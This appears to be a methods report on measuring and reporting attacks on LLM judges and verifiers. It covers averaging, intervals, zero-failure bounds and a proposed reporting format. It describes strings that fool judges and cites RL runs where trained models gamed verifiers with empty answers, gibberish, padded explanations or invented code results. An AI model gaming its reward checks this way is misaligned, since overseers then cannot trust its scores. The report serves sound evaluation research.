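Averages over attacks raise the same question of what to include. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks as well as the unmodified requests. By keyword matching, the eight attacks have a mean success rate of 68.3%. Including the unmodified requests as a ninth condition lowers the mean to 62.1%, although no attack has become less effective. Under the other two scoring methods, the mean falls from 20.0% to 17.9% and from 26.8% to 24.7%. The unmodified requests are useful as a baseline, but they don't belong in an average over attacks.

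### The effect of dataset size

In the AdvJudge-Zero study, Li and colleagues report results for AIME and MATH separately. For Llama-3.3-70B with the ten hand-picked strings, the any-of-ten rate is 32.7% on AIME and 68.0% on MATH. Weighting the two datasets equally gives an average of 50.3%, while pooling their prompts gives 65.4%, because MATH would supply 93% of the pool (11,400 prompts, compared with 887 from AIME).

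The average over datasets is less precise than the pooled average. For a rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.3 points on AIME and ±0.9 on MATH. Because the average over datasets gives the noisier AIME rate half the weight, its interval is about ±1.7 points, compared with ±0.9 for the pooled average.

A large difference in task size doesn't always change the average much. Li, Xu and colleagues' RobustJudge uses 56 cases for its smallest task, logical reasoning, and 600 for its largest, machine translation. Its pairwise attack success rates, averaged over three attacks and four judges, range from about 28% to 74% across the eight tasks. If every case were counted, the pooled average would be about 50% and the average of tasks about 47%. They are close because the largest task and the three smallest all have fairly low rates. But only one of the eight tasks has a rate within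 ten percentage points of either average.

The rate for a single task is also an average over judges. On mathematics, the average is about 30%, but the rate is 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

A simple way to show such variation is to print the standard deviation beside the mean, as Li, Xu and colleagues do for defences on six translation directions. The language-model detector let through a mean of 66.7% of harmless inputs, with a standard deviation of 30.1 points. Since no direction can exceed 100%, a standard deviation that large means the detector must have let through 44% or less in at least one direction.

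### When to average, and with which weights

Averages are still useful. Someone choosing among 40 models can't weigh 100 results for each, and readers with different uses may need one common figure. Averaging also reduces noise. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for a rate near 50% extends about 14 points on either side, but pooling twenty such datasets narrows the interval to about three points on either side.

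Changing the weights may also have little effect on the ranking. *GENEB* compared the two averages for 40 models on 100 tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests AI research agents on finding and organising papers, ranked seven agents in the same order with either average. Both papers measure ability rather than resistance to attack. Rankings of judges may be less stable, because the judges in Zhao and colleagues' study fail on different datasets and the study has only five.

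The pooled average is right when the cases are a representative sample of the evaluator's future work, because each dataset then has about the same share of the average as it will have of that work. It also suits questions about individual cases. *TaxoBench* pools the share of relevant papers found so that each paper gets equal weight, rather than each survey that lists them.

Dataset sizes often have nothing to do with how a judge or classifier will be used, though. Zhao and colleagues took a subset of NaturalReasoning to save computing time, so its 5,000 questions are a poor reason to give it more than five times the weight of AIME. Averaging over datasets is better when they represent equally important kinds of task and their sizes are accidents of how they were built. If several datasets test nearly the same thing, it is better still to average within categories first, then across them.

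An operator who knows the expected mix of work can do without both conventions and calculate

expected rate = sum of all *w(d)* × *r(d)*,

where *w(d)* is the share of the work that resembles dataset *d*. For an evaluator that will work in only one area, the rate for that area is enough. If an attacker can choose the area, the highest rate of any dataset is the more relevant figure.

A paper also needs to state which average it used for each metric. In one table, *TaxoBench* pools recall but averages precision over surveys, then combines the two into an F1 score. *TaxoBench* tested six definitions of recall to confirm which one matched the published column.

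### Uncertainty when verdicts share a case

When researchers try ten attacks on one case, the ten verdicts tend to be similar, because some cases are easier to flip than others. An ordinary confidence interval treats these verdicts as independent, which usually makes it too narrow.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction from the social sciences called the clustered standard error. For *n* verdicts with mean *m*, where each verdict *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

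clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s* − *m*)(*s′* − *m*)

The sum runs over all pairs of two separate verdicts on the same case, counting each pair in both orders. The standard error is the square root of this variance. If verdicts on the same case tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens. If they always agree, each case counts as a single observation, no matter how many attacks the researchers tried.

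Nguyen and colleagues use the same 50 requests for eight attacks and three models, which gives 1,200 outcomes. Under their most detailed scoring method, the mean attack success rate is 26.8%. The 95% interval would extend 2.5 percentage points either side of that mean if all outcomes were independent, and 12.3 points if each request had the same outcome for every attack and model. The actual margin lies between these two values, and calculating it requires the outcome table.

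In larger studies, the correction may not change the conclusion. Claude's 28.2% on AIME comes from 9,330 verdicts on 933 questions, so the interval extends between 0.9 and 2.9 points on either side. GPT-4o's 3.6% is far outside even the wider interval. An any-of-K rate doesn't need this correction for repeated attacks, because each case contributes only one outcome.

Testing judges on the same cases can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose an attack fools judge X on 20 of 100 cases, and judge Y on 14 of those 20 and no others. Treating the judges' results as unrelated gives a difference of 6 points, plus or minus 10.4. Calculating the difference case by case gives 6 points, plus or minus 4.7, because the judges disagree on only six cases and X fails on all six.

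Small datasets need different methods for estimating uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When no attack succeeds, that interval has zero width, as if the rate were certainly zero. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for simple rates. For 0 successes in 50 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

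Bowyer and colleagues also argue that each sub-task needs its own interval, because cases from different sub-tasks don't come from the same distribution. In Li and colleagues' test of strings appended to wrong solutions, Llama-3.2-3B has rates of 62%, 32%, 2% and 14% on the four datasets, with 50 prompts each. The paper reports a mean of 27.5% and a 95% interval from 21.8% to 34.1%, calculated as if all 200 prompts were one sample. Three of the four rates fall outside that interval.

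The interval describes how much the mean might change with other prompts from the same four datasets, but not what would happen on a fifth. Treating the four datasets as a random sample of possible datasets gives an interval for the mean from 0% to about 69%. This interval is only a rough guide, because clustered intervals are also unreliable with so little data, but it more realistically shows how little we can learn from four datasets about a new kind of task.

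## Do these scores predict what happens when the evaluator is used?

Researchers choose the inputs for a robustness test, but an evaluator in use must judge whatever users, attackers or a model in training send it. A few studies have measured both a test score and what happened in use, and the score was sometimes a fair guide. But in one study, a judge with a very low failure rate in the test failed in every training run, while a judge with a failure rate near 100% on most datasets did not.

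### The same strings, added to a wrong answer

The headline rates in the AdvJudge-Zero study come from a test in which a short string replaces the whole answer. A model in training is more likely to produce a wrong answer with something extra in it, so Li and colleagues also built a more realistic test. They took the reference answer to a different question, put it in a short sentence like those that end a solution, and added one string. The table gives any-of-K rates, averaged over the four datasets.

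| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |

The order changes along with the level. Omni-Judge has the lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second.

Some of the drop may come from smaller pools, because the second test used only the strongest few hundred strings for most of the general-purpose judges. Smaller pools probably don't explain a drop from 100% to 8%, though, because cutting the pool for Llama-3.3-70B from 936 strings to 70 still left a rate of 71% on MATH.

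On Multi-subject RLVR, Omni-Judge's rate was higher when strings followed a wrong answer (70.0%) than when they replaced the answer (49.5%). The replacement rate is therefore not always an upper bound, although Li and colleagues treat it as one.

### Training a model against the judge

Neither test shows whether a model would find a judge's weaknesses without help. To check this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They gave the model no attack strings. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of four problems, for a total of 8,000 answers per run. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards for answers to the same problem.

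The researchers did ten runs with the original judge and ten with a hardened version, then repeated the experiment on GSM8K. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

| Dataset | Judge | Collapsed runs | Wrong answers accepted: mean | Median | Answers actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 655 | 168 | 15.4% |
| MATH | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 42 | 40 | 19.0% |
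| GSM8K | Original | 3 of 10 | 665 | 86 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 27 | 17 | 12.8% |

Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrong answers it accepted were empty, because the model had learned to get the reward by submitting empty answers.

The test score and the training outcome agree here. Hardening lowered the judge's any-of-K rate on strings from other model families from 98.3% to 0.4%, and cut the number of empty answers the judge accepted during training from 11,594 to 74.

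The number of collapsed runs is a coarse measure, however. The three collapsed GSM8K runs had 236, 275 and 5,629 accepted wrong answers, so a threshold of 300 would have counted only one of them as collapsed. If hardening made no difference, there would still be about an 11% chance that all three collapses occurred in the original judge's ten runs, and a 1.6% chance for all five collapses on MATH. On GSM8K, the number of accepted wrong answers is better evidence, since no run with the hardened judge had more than 68. Two of the hardened judge's MATH runs also broke down in a way that the definition of collapse doesn't cover, ending with answers that averaged under 30 words.

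A larger model exploited the original judge less. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers. None of these runs counts as collapsed, but the last was nine wrong answers short of the threshold.

### Two judges with misleading scores

General-Verifier's any-of-K rate was below 4% on all four datasets when strings replaced the answer. Li and colleagues used it as the reward in five training runs, and all five collapsed. In each run, about half of the 8,000 outputs were wrong answers that it accepted. Omni-Judge had rates of 96.5%, 99.4% and 99.8% on the three mathematics datasets, but training against its unhardened version did not collapse.

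Li and colleagues attribute the first result to the reasoning that General-Verifier writes before its verdict. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one in that reasoning and then approved the solution. The test had used short strings, so it contained no half-finished solutions.

By contrast, the test exposed a real weakness in Omni-Judge that the small model didn't trigger in training. Most of the strings that fool Omni-Judge imitate the formatting that separates turns in a chat, and the small model never wrote anything like them. It wrote empty, repetitive and ordinary wrong answers, which Omni-Judge rejected. A different model might still write strings that fool Omni-Judge during training.

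General-Verifier's score of under 4% may also have been unusually low. When Li and colleagues tried ten strings of another kind, at least one fooled it on 32% of MATH questions, though on only 1% of GSM8K questions. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested other patterns, and the most successful fooled it 28.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a phrase that fooled it on 87.0% of AIME questions, but Li and colleagues report 0% for all ten strings from that study, so they must have run the verifier differently. Taken together, these results would have made the collapses less surprising.

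This comparison covers only two judges, and the trained model had half a billion parameters. Five collapses in five runs imply a true collapse rate of at least 55% with 95% confidence, but only for this combination of model, data and training method. The results show that a test can miss inputs that matter in training. They don't show that a low test score makes failure in training more likely, because the two judges also have different weaknesses.

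### When test scores have predicted training outcomes

Huang and colleagues found mismatches in separate experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a two-stage verifier, in which a language model rechecked answers that hand-written rules had rejected. They compared an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model in this role with a version they had fine-tuned to check answers.

The fine-tuned version was more accurate on a fixed test set, recognising 62% of the correct answers instead of 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. In the researchers' attack test, gibberish fooled it only 10.6% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary version. But after it had been used to train a model for about 450 iterations, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a reference, rated the answers as getting worse. The model was submitting single symbols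 and long runs of gibberish.

The model in training never exploited the ordinary version, although single symbols and similar empty responses had fooled it 23.6% of the time in the attack test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. For a third verifier, xVerify-3B, the test result matched the outcome. None of the six main attack patterns fooled it more than 1.1% of the time, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout training.

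A theory of random errors helps explain why a fixed error rate can mislead. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), whether a model improves depends on the sign of

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

If *J* is positive, right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, and the model improves. This makes training fairly tolerant of random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered a model's best score on programming tests only from 0.892 to 0.869.

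General-Verifier also accepted 99 of 100 correct answers in one check, so its test results would put *J* at about 0.95, and the theory would predict steady improvement. But its errors weren't random, and a model can learn to produce the answers that a verifier gets wrong. The false acceptance rate then rises during training, above the rate measured beforehand.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect arithmetic verifier and used it to train a model. One version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned the same reward. Other versions accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the model added it to mostly correct working and stopped improving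 early. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began writing code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the initial false acceptance rate was very low. Systematic false rejections mostly only delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid them.

A better-designed test may still predict the kind of failure. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which reasons were relevant, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. Before training, they measured how often each flawed verifier gave the worse of two explanations a higher score, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

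One verifier gave full credit for any list of reasons long enough to settle the decision. It scored the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time, and its scores were too high overall. The model trained with it learned to pad its lists, and the verifier's average score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A verifier based on Claude Haiku made this ranking error only 9.0% of the time and scored slightly too low. Training with it did no measurable harm.

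For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Repeats with other software and a second model found a difference in the same direction but less damage. The loss from padding was 0.218 points in the original experiments and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats. The test included padded explanations, which the model later learned to write. That is probably why it worked better than a list of strings the model may never write.

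### A commercial judging service

Only one test here, a small one, used a deployed commercial judge. Li, Xu and colleagues used RobustJudge on two versions of an Alibaba Cloud judging service. Standard attacks, including some that had worked on other judges, hardly changed the scores of a flawed response. A stronger combination of methods raised the overall score to about 8 out of 10 in both versions, even though the response still contained its original errors. The scores varied widely, and some variants of the attack lowered them.

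This was a single response, so it gives no success rate, but it shows that the failure of standard attacks was weak evidence that the service was robust.

Testing the model behind a service wouldn't reliably predict how often attacks on the service succeed either, because the grading prompt has a large effect. In the same study, one attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 6.7% of the time with one widely used grading prompt and 73.3% with another. Alibaba doesn't disclose its service's prompt or model version, so customers can't tell whether an earlier result still applies.

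### What zero failures can show

Suppose an evaluator makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If an evaluator makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%, so it could still make 10,000 errors in a million verdicts on similar cases. By the same formula, if ten training runs with the hardened judge produce no collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 26%.

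In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many trials are needed to detect rare harmful outputs from AI models. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator's errors. If an evaluator errs 1% of the time, a test needs 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no errors below 5%. For an error rate of 0.1% it needs about 3,000 trials, and for 0.001% about 300,000.

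Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the question is whether the error rate is *p*₁ or a lower, acceptable *p*₀. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*.

Observing 300 trials without a failure cuts the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of 4.5, but cuts the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.2. The cut needed depends on the stakes. If using an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, they must fall to 1 to 100. That takes 915 trials without a failure in the first comparison and about 9,200 in the second.

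All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were ten attacks on each of 30 cases, and outcomes on the same case had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 158 independent trials, and the bound would be about 1.9%. Kaur cautions that this adjustment is approximate. When an attacker adapts each attempt to the previous result, she counts the whole campaign as one trial.

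More trials of the same kind can't fix every problem. A test that finds no errors limits the error rate on cases like those tested. It places no limit on errors in use unless there is reason to think the cases in use are similar, because the evaluator might always fail on a kind of input that is common in practice but absent from the test. For General-Verifier, half-finished solutions were that kind of input. Testing it on a million more short strings would have made its score more precise without revealing the problem.

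The attacks must also be able to find a weakness. Kaur recommends trying them on a system known to have the fault. But a high attack success rate on weak judges is not enough to make a clean result informative. If a set of attacks would succeed against 90% of weak judges and 10% of sound ones, a clean result cuts the odds that a judge is weak by a factor of nine. If the attacks would succeed against 85% of sound judges instead of 10%, the factor is only 1.5.

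### Choosing a score for each use

The most useful score depends on who produces the inputs, how many tries they get and what each kind of error costs.

| Use | Most relevant rate | Attempts to allow | Errors to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | False acceptance on the trained model's own answers, measured throughout training | All the answers in a run | False acceptance and false rejection |
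| Leaderboard | Success of the best single attack, and its effect on rank | The submissions that the rules allow | Undeserved wins and undeserved losses |
| High-volume filter | False acceptance under attack at the threshold in use | The tries a user gets before a block | False acceptance, and false rejection of ordinary traffic |
| Safety test | Errors on the tested model's replies | The same number as in the safety test | False successes and missed successes |

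When an evaluator supplies the training reward, its average accuracy matters less than whether the model finds an error it can exploit. An error that affects one answer in a thousand will appear about eight times in 8,000 answers. False acceptance deserves more weight because it can make training collapse, but false rejection also does harm. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, replacing a purely rule-based verifier, which rejected many correct answers, with the two-stage one raised the trained model's average score by 2.3 points. An average over tasks can also hide where the errors are. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak programming tests did little harm on average, but nearly half of the reward they gave in error went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

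On a leaderboard, an entrant usually has to use the same attack on every question, so the success rate of the best single attack is a better guide than the any-of-K rate. The any-of-K rate becomes relevant if the questions are public and the entrant can run the judge privately. When Li, Xu and colleagues had a judge pick the best of several responses, an attacked response generally won less often as the number of candidates rose from two to ten. A rate from pairwise comparisons may therefore overstate the risk on a leaderboard that ranks many responses at once.

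Ordinary accuracy is also a fairly good predictor of how well an evaluator selects the best of several replies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted reward models' performance at this task. When reward models were used to train other models, the result also depended on whether the two models came from the same family.

A high-volume filter receives mostly harmless traffic, so even a small false rejection rate affects many people. The operator can partly control the risk from harmful requests by limiting how many attempts each user gets. If a filter lets through 1% of independent harmful attempts, blocking a user after five keeps the chance that at least one attempt gets through to about 5%.

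In a safety test, a judge's false successes and missed successes both distort the measured rate of harmful replies. Missed successes also make finding no harmful replies weaker evidence of safety. If a judge recognises 65% of harmful replies, finding none in 300 replies gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 1.5%, instead of the 1% for a judge that misses none. If it recognises only 6%, as the weakest judge in Gao's study did, the upper bound is about 17%.

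## What should a comparable robustness report contain?

Zhao et al. and Li et al. tested nominally the same ten strings on Omni-Judge, the open judge for mathematical answers, and got opposite results. Zhao et al. found that the most successful string alone got past the judge on 49.4% of MATH questions. Li et al. found that at least one of the ten strings got past it on 0.01% of MATH questions. The rate for at least one string can't be lower than the rate for any single string, so the two studies can't have measured the same thing.

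### Tracing the Omni-Judge discrepancy

The gap also appears on datasets other than MATH. Zhao and colleagues' highest single-string rates were 13.9% on AIME, 24.9% on GSM8K and 54.1% on Multi-subject RLVR. Li and colleagues' any-of-ten rates on the same datasets were 0%, 0% and 0.34%.

Different questions can't explain the gap between the two studies' results. Zhao and colleagues used the 5,000 MATH test questions, and Li and colleagues used up to 11,400 from a training split. MATH has only 12,500 problems, so if those 11,400 are all different, at most 1,100 of the test questions are missing from the second study. The most successful string worked on about 2,470 test questions, so at least 1,370 of those must appear in both studies. A rate of 0.01% on 11,400 questions is about one question.

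The prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Both papers print their Omni-Judge templates, which look the same, and both teams ran the judge at temperature 0. A small formatting difference might have disabled the most successful string, but five others had rates between 27.0% and 43.4% in the first study.

A likelier cause is how each team read the verdict. The template calls for Omni-Judge to write a short report that states the student's final answer, then gives a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, then justifies it. Li and colleagues stopped the output after five tokens (words or pieces of words) and took the verdict from the first token. They checked that the verdict comes first in the output of five general-purpose models, but Omni-Judge wasn't among them.

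Other judges in both studies fit this explanation. The table compares their results on MATH.

| Judge | Text before the verdict | Best single string, Zhao and colleagues | Any of ten, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | The student's answer | 49.4% | 0.01% |
| General-Verifier | Step-by-step reasoning | 66.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.0% | 55.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR | None | 0.3% | 0.55% |
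| Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge | None | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The results are compatible for the three judges that answer immediately but contradictory for the two that write something before answering. On the other three datasets the studies share, the results for the first three judges conflict only for Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-subject RLVR, and that conflict is small.

An empty response could cause this pattern. If Omni-Judge has to state the student's answer and there isn't one, it may generate an answer and then mark it correct, as General-Verifier did in Li and colleagues' training runs. A judge that has to give its verdict immediately doesn't state the student's answer first.

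This remains a hypothesis. In another test, Li and colleagues recorded Omni-Judge as accepting at least 98.5% of correct answers, so their set-up could read acceptances from this judge. They don't explain how it did so with a template that puts the verdict later. They also don't mention the earlier study's higher rates in their main text, and they conclude from the near-zero ones that Omni-Judge's weakness is specific to the newly discovered strings. If the earlier rates are right for the judge as people normally run it, that conclusion is wrong. Checking a few of the judge's saved replies from each study would probably settle the question.

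### What the published recommendations ask for

Four papers recommend fuller reporting of attack success rates, and all four are about attacks on chat models.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define the quantity each rate is meant to measure and to compare rates only if those quantities are comparable. Researchers should also check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack. These requirements apply to testing that produces rates for comparison, whereas a tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible needs one good example.

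Nguyen and colleagues recommend explicit definitions of success, equal numbers of replies, validated evaluators and results for repeated attempts. They also want the validation to cover any step that picks one reply out of many before scoring. Maple and colleagues ask for the success rate for every setting tested, plus the best rate, the mean, their Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage.

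Beyer and colleagues focus more on data and software. Common test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and many papers use a subset, sometimes without documenting how they chose it. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting intervals, using full datasets or fixed subsets, and testing whether a model refuses harmless requests. They also show that small software choices can change the results substantially. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 71% to 85% of the time, depending on which reasonable chat template, token filter and numerical precision were used, and 47% of the time without a system message.

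The four papers agree that an attack success rate means little without the settings used to measure it, but they differ on what makes two rates comparable. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to use the same prompts, while Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same prompts is neither necessary nor sufficient. For evaluators, using the same cases is still a good default, because readers can easily check that two studies did so and paired comparisons are more precise.

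Maple and colleagues' Union Coverage also needs the equal-budget baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues propose. For 36 settings, this baseline is 36 attempts with the unmodified request.

Most of the recommendations need some adaptation to apply to evaluators. The right-hand column is this report's proposal, not part of the published recommendations.

| Recommendation for chat models | Counterpart for evaluators |
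|---|---|
| Check that complying with each request would be harmful (Chouldechova and colleagues) | Check that each answer labelled wrong is wrong, and is still wrong after the attack |
| Measure the judge's errors for each target and attack (Chouldechova and colleagues) | Check the reference labels for each dataset and attack |
| Give the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack (Chouldechova and colleagues) | Resubmit the unmodified answer as many times, or try the same number of ordinary strings |
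| List every setting and report Union Coverage (Maple and colleagues) | Identify every string by a code and report the any-of-K rate, with K and the rule for choosing the strings |
| Test for refusals of harmless requests (Beyer and colleagues) | Measure false rejection, with and without the attack |
| Report failures over repeated attempts (Nguyen and colleagues) | Do the same if verdicts vary between runs or authors can reword their answers |

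The baseline needs the most thought. When a string replaces the whole answer, there is no unmodified answer to resubmit, and ordinary wrong answers may be too easy a comparison. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B accepted at most 2% of ordinary wrong answers, but it accepted one everyday word in place of the answer on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. Removing every string with special formatting, answer labels or verdict words lowered the any-of-K rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Much of this judge's weakness is therefore a tendency to accept many kinds of short text, which a baseline of ordinary strings would reveal.

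For Omni-Judge, the same filter lowered the rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, so ordinary strings would probably give a low baseline rate, and most of the effect would come from the attack strings.

### A short table, filled in

A comparable report could have two parts, a short table of results and the full record behind them. The format is proposed here, but most of its lines come from published work. The mean, best and combined rates follow Maple and colleagues, the results by number of attempts follow Nguyen and colleagues, and the equal-budget baseline follows Chouldechova and colleagues. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting intervals and false rejection. Conditional ASR and robust accuracy come from research on text and image classifiers. The new parts are requiring all of these for evaluators, fixing K and the rule for choosing the strings, and naming the worst dataset.

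The table below applies the format to the invented example of twenty wrong answers and three attacks.

| Line | Result | 95% interval | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, clean | 4/20 = 20% | 8% to 42% | Whether the judge is good enough without an attack |
| False rejection, clean | Missing: no right answers in the test | | Whether the judge would reject too much good work |
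| Conditional ASR, any of three | 7/16 = 43.75% | 23% to 67% | Whether a defence against these attacks is worth having |
| Robust accuracy, any of three | 9/20 = 45% | 26% to 66% | Which judge to choose, if all graded the same cases |
| Mean rate of the three attacks | 9/48 = 18.75% | 7% to 30% | How much to worry about an attacker who can't test first |
| Worst single attack | Attack 2: 4/16 = 25% | 10% to 50% | Which attack to defend against first |
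| Success by number of attempts | Missing: one attempt per attack | | How many submissions to allow |
| Dataset A | 5/14 = 35.7% | 16% to 61% | Whether to use the judge for work like A |
| Dataset B (worst) | 2/2 = 100% | 34% to 100% | Whether to use the judge for work like B |
| Unattacked baseline, three attempts | Missing: one clean run | | Whether to blame the attacks or repetition |

The interval for the mean accounts for all three attacks using the same answers, but it is only approximate with so few answers. The others are Wilson intervals. The interval for attack 2 is slightly too favourable to the attack because it is not adjusted for picking attack 2 for its highest rate.

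The first line shows that the judge accepts eleven wrong answers under at least one attack, and that it accepts four of those without any attack. Someone who saw only the 43.75% might conclude that the judge needs a defence against these attacks, without knowing that even a perfect defence would leave those four errors. Dataset B has the worst possible rate, but that rate comes from only two answers, so it makes sense to collect more answers like those in B before deciding whether to use the judge for them.

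The three missing lines would require different numbers of extra verdicts. The example has 80 verdicts, one clean and three attacked for each of 20 wrong answers. Two more clean runs would add 40 verdicts and supply the baseline. Grading 20 right answers clean and under each attack would add 80 and show how the attacks affect false rejection as well. Raising the number of attempts per attack from one to five would add 240 for the wrong answers alone.

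### The record behind the table

The second part is the outcome table. It also lists each case's dataset and correct verdict and, where the evaluator gives one, the numerical score behind each verdict. Unreadable replies need their own code so that readers can decide how to count them. Anyone can then recompute every line of the short table or calculate a rate that the researchers left out.

Kaur points out that relabelling or aggregating test results can't add to the evidence they contain, so the record also limits what any summary can show.

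The record should come with the evaluator's exact version, complete prompt, threshold and any other settings that affect the verdict. The Omni-Judge discrepancy suggests also reporting the maximum output length and the rule for extracting a verdict from the output, which are easy to overlook. Saving the raw replies is better still, because other researchers can then apply a different extraction rule without rerunning the evaluator.

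People should also check a sample of the counted successes and failures. Li and colleagues checked the successes against a hardened version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR, which accepted 18 of 685 new candidate answers. Fifteen of the 18 used a different kind of attack, which the hardening wasn't meant to stop. One was a correct answer with different spacing, so the judge was right to accept it. The other two were mistakes of the kind under study, one about capitalization and one about a coefficient. The success rate is 2.6% if all 18 count and 0.3% if only those two do. Either rate is reasonable, depending on the question, and publishing the record of the check lets readers choose.

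### Cost and the demand for one number

Maple and colleagues answer the objection that a fuller report takes too much work by pointing out that anyone who reports the best setting has already tested the others. Those results are enough to calculate the mean, the any-of-K rate, the rates by dataset and the intervals, but the baseline, the good cases and the repeated attempts need new verdicts.

Collecting those verdicts takes a lot of computation when the pool of strings is large. Testing all 936 strings for Llama-3.3-70B on 11,400 MATH questions takes about 10.7 million verdicts, and a baseline with the same number of attempts would double that. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by using fewer questions and keeping all the strings. A random sample of 500 questions needs 468,000 verdicts and gives a margin of error of at most about 4.4 points. Sampling questions doesn't bias the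 any-of-K rate, because each sampled question is still tested with every string, but dropping strings would change what the rate measures.

The sample should be public and fixed. Beyer and colleagues warn that when every paper picks its own subset, later researchers have to rerun all the earlier methods to make a fair comparison. This creates more work for other researchers than the original team saved by using a subset.

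Leaderboard operators and buyers still want one number to rank by. Robust accuracy is a reasonable choice for a general ranking because it counts clean errors as well as those the attack causes. The ranking requires the same cases and attacks for every evaluator, and the test set needs good cases as well as bad ones. A limit on false rejection would add a safeguard. At 5%, for example, it would exclude the version of Omni-Judge that Li and colleagues hardened with five strings. Choosing the limit and K involves judgements about trade-offs, and publishing both lets a reader with other priorities make a different ranking from the same record.

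A ranking for a specific use should rely on the rate that matches that use, such as the rate of false acceptance of a model's own answers during training.

### Secrecy, adaptation and tuning

To avoid giving attackers working strings, researchers can replace each string in the complete record with a code and publish only the verdicts, which are enough to calculate every rate in the short table. Li and colleagues plan a similar release to registered researchers, but theirs includes the strings and requires an academic affiliation.

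Codes do hide whether a string contains the right answer to a question, so researchers should mark those pairings before they release the record.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Because Zhao and colleagues published their ten strings, a second team could try them on the same judge and find conflicting results. If a record uses codes in place of the strings, readers can check the arithmetic but can't repeat the test. Giving the strings to the evaluator's developers and a few independent teams would keep some of the benefit of publishing them.

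Another objection is that attackers adapt, so a score on a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. Li and colleagues' hardened version of Qwen3-30B had an average any-of-K rate of 0.42% on 421 strings from other model families. When the researchers searched for new strings using the hardened judge's own outputs, none of 807 candidates worked. But when they repeated the original search on two other models, the 3,954 new strings had a combined rate of 10.25%. Part of the increase must come from having more than nine times as many strings, so the two rates don't show how much weaker the judge is against a typical new string. A report therefore needs to give the date of the test, the size of the pool and how the researchers obtained it.

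Adaptive tests can also be more informative than larger fixed ones. Kaur calculates that if a campaign would beat 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, its failure is as much evidence of soundness as about 4,400 prompts without an error in a fixed test that has to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Alongside the fixed test, a report could therefore include one serious attempt to beat the evaluator by people who know it, with how long they tried and what access they had.

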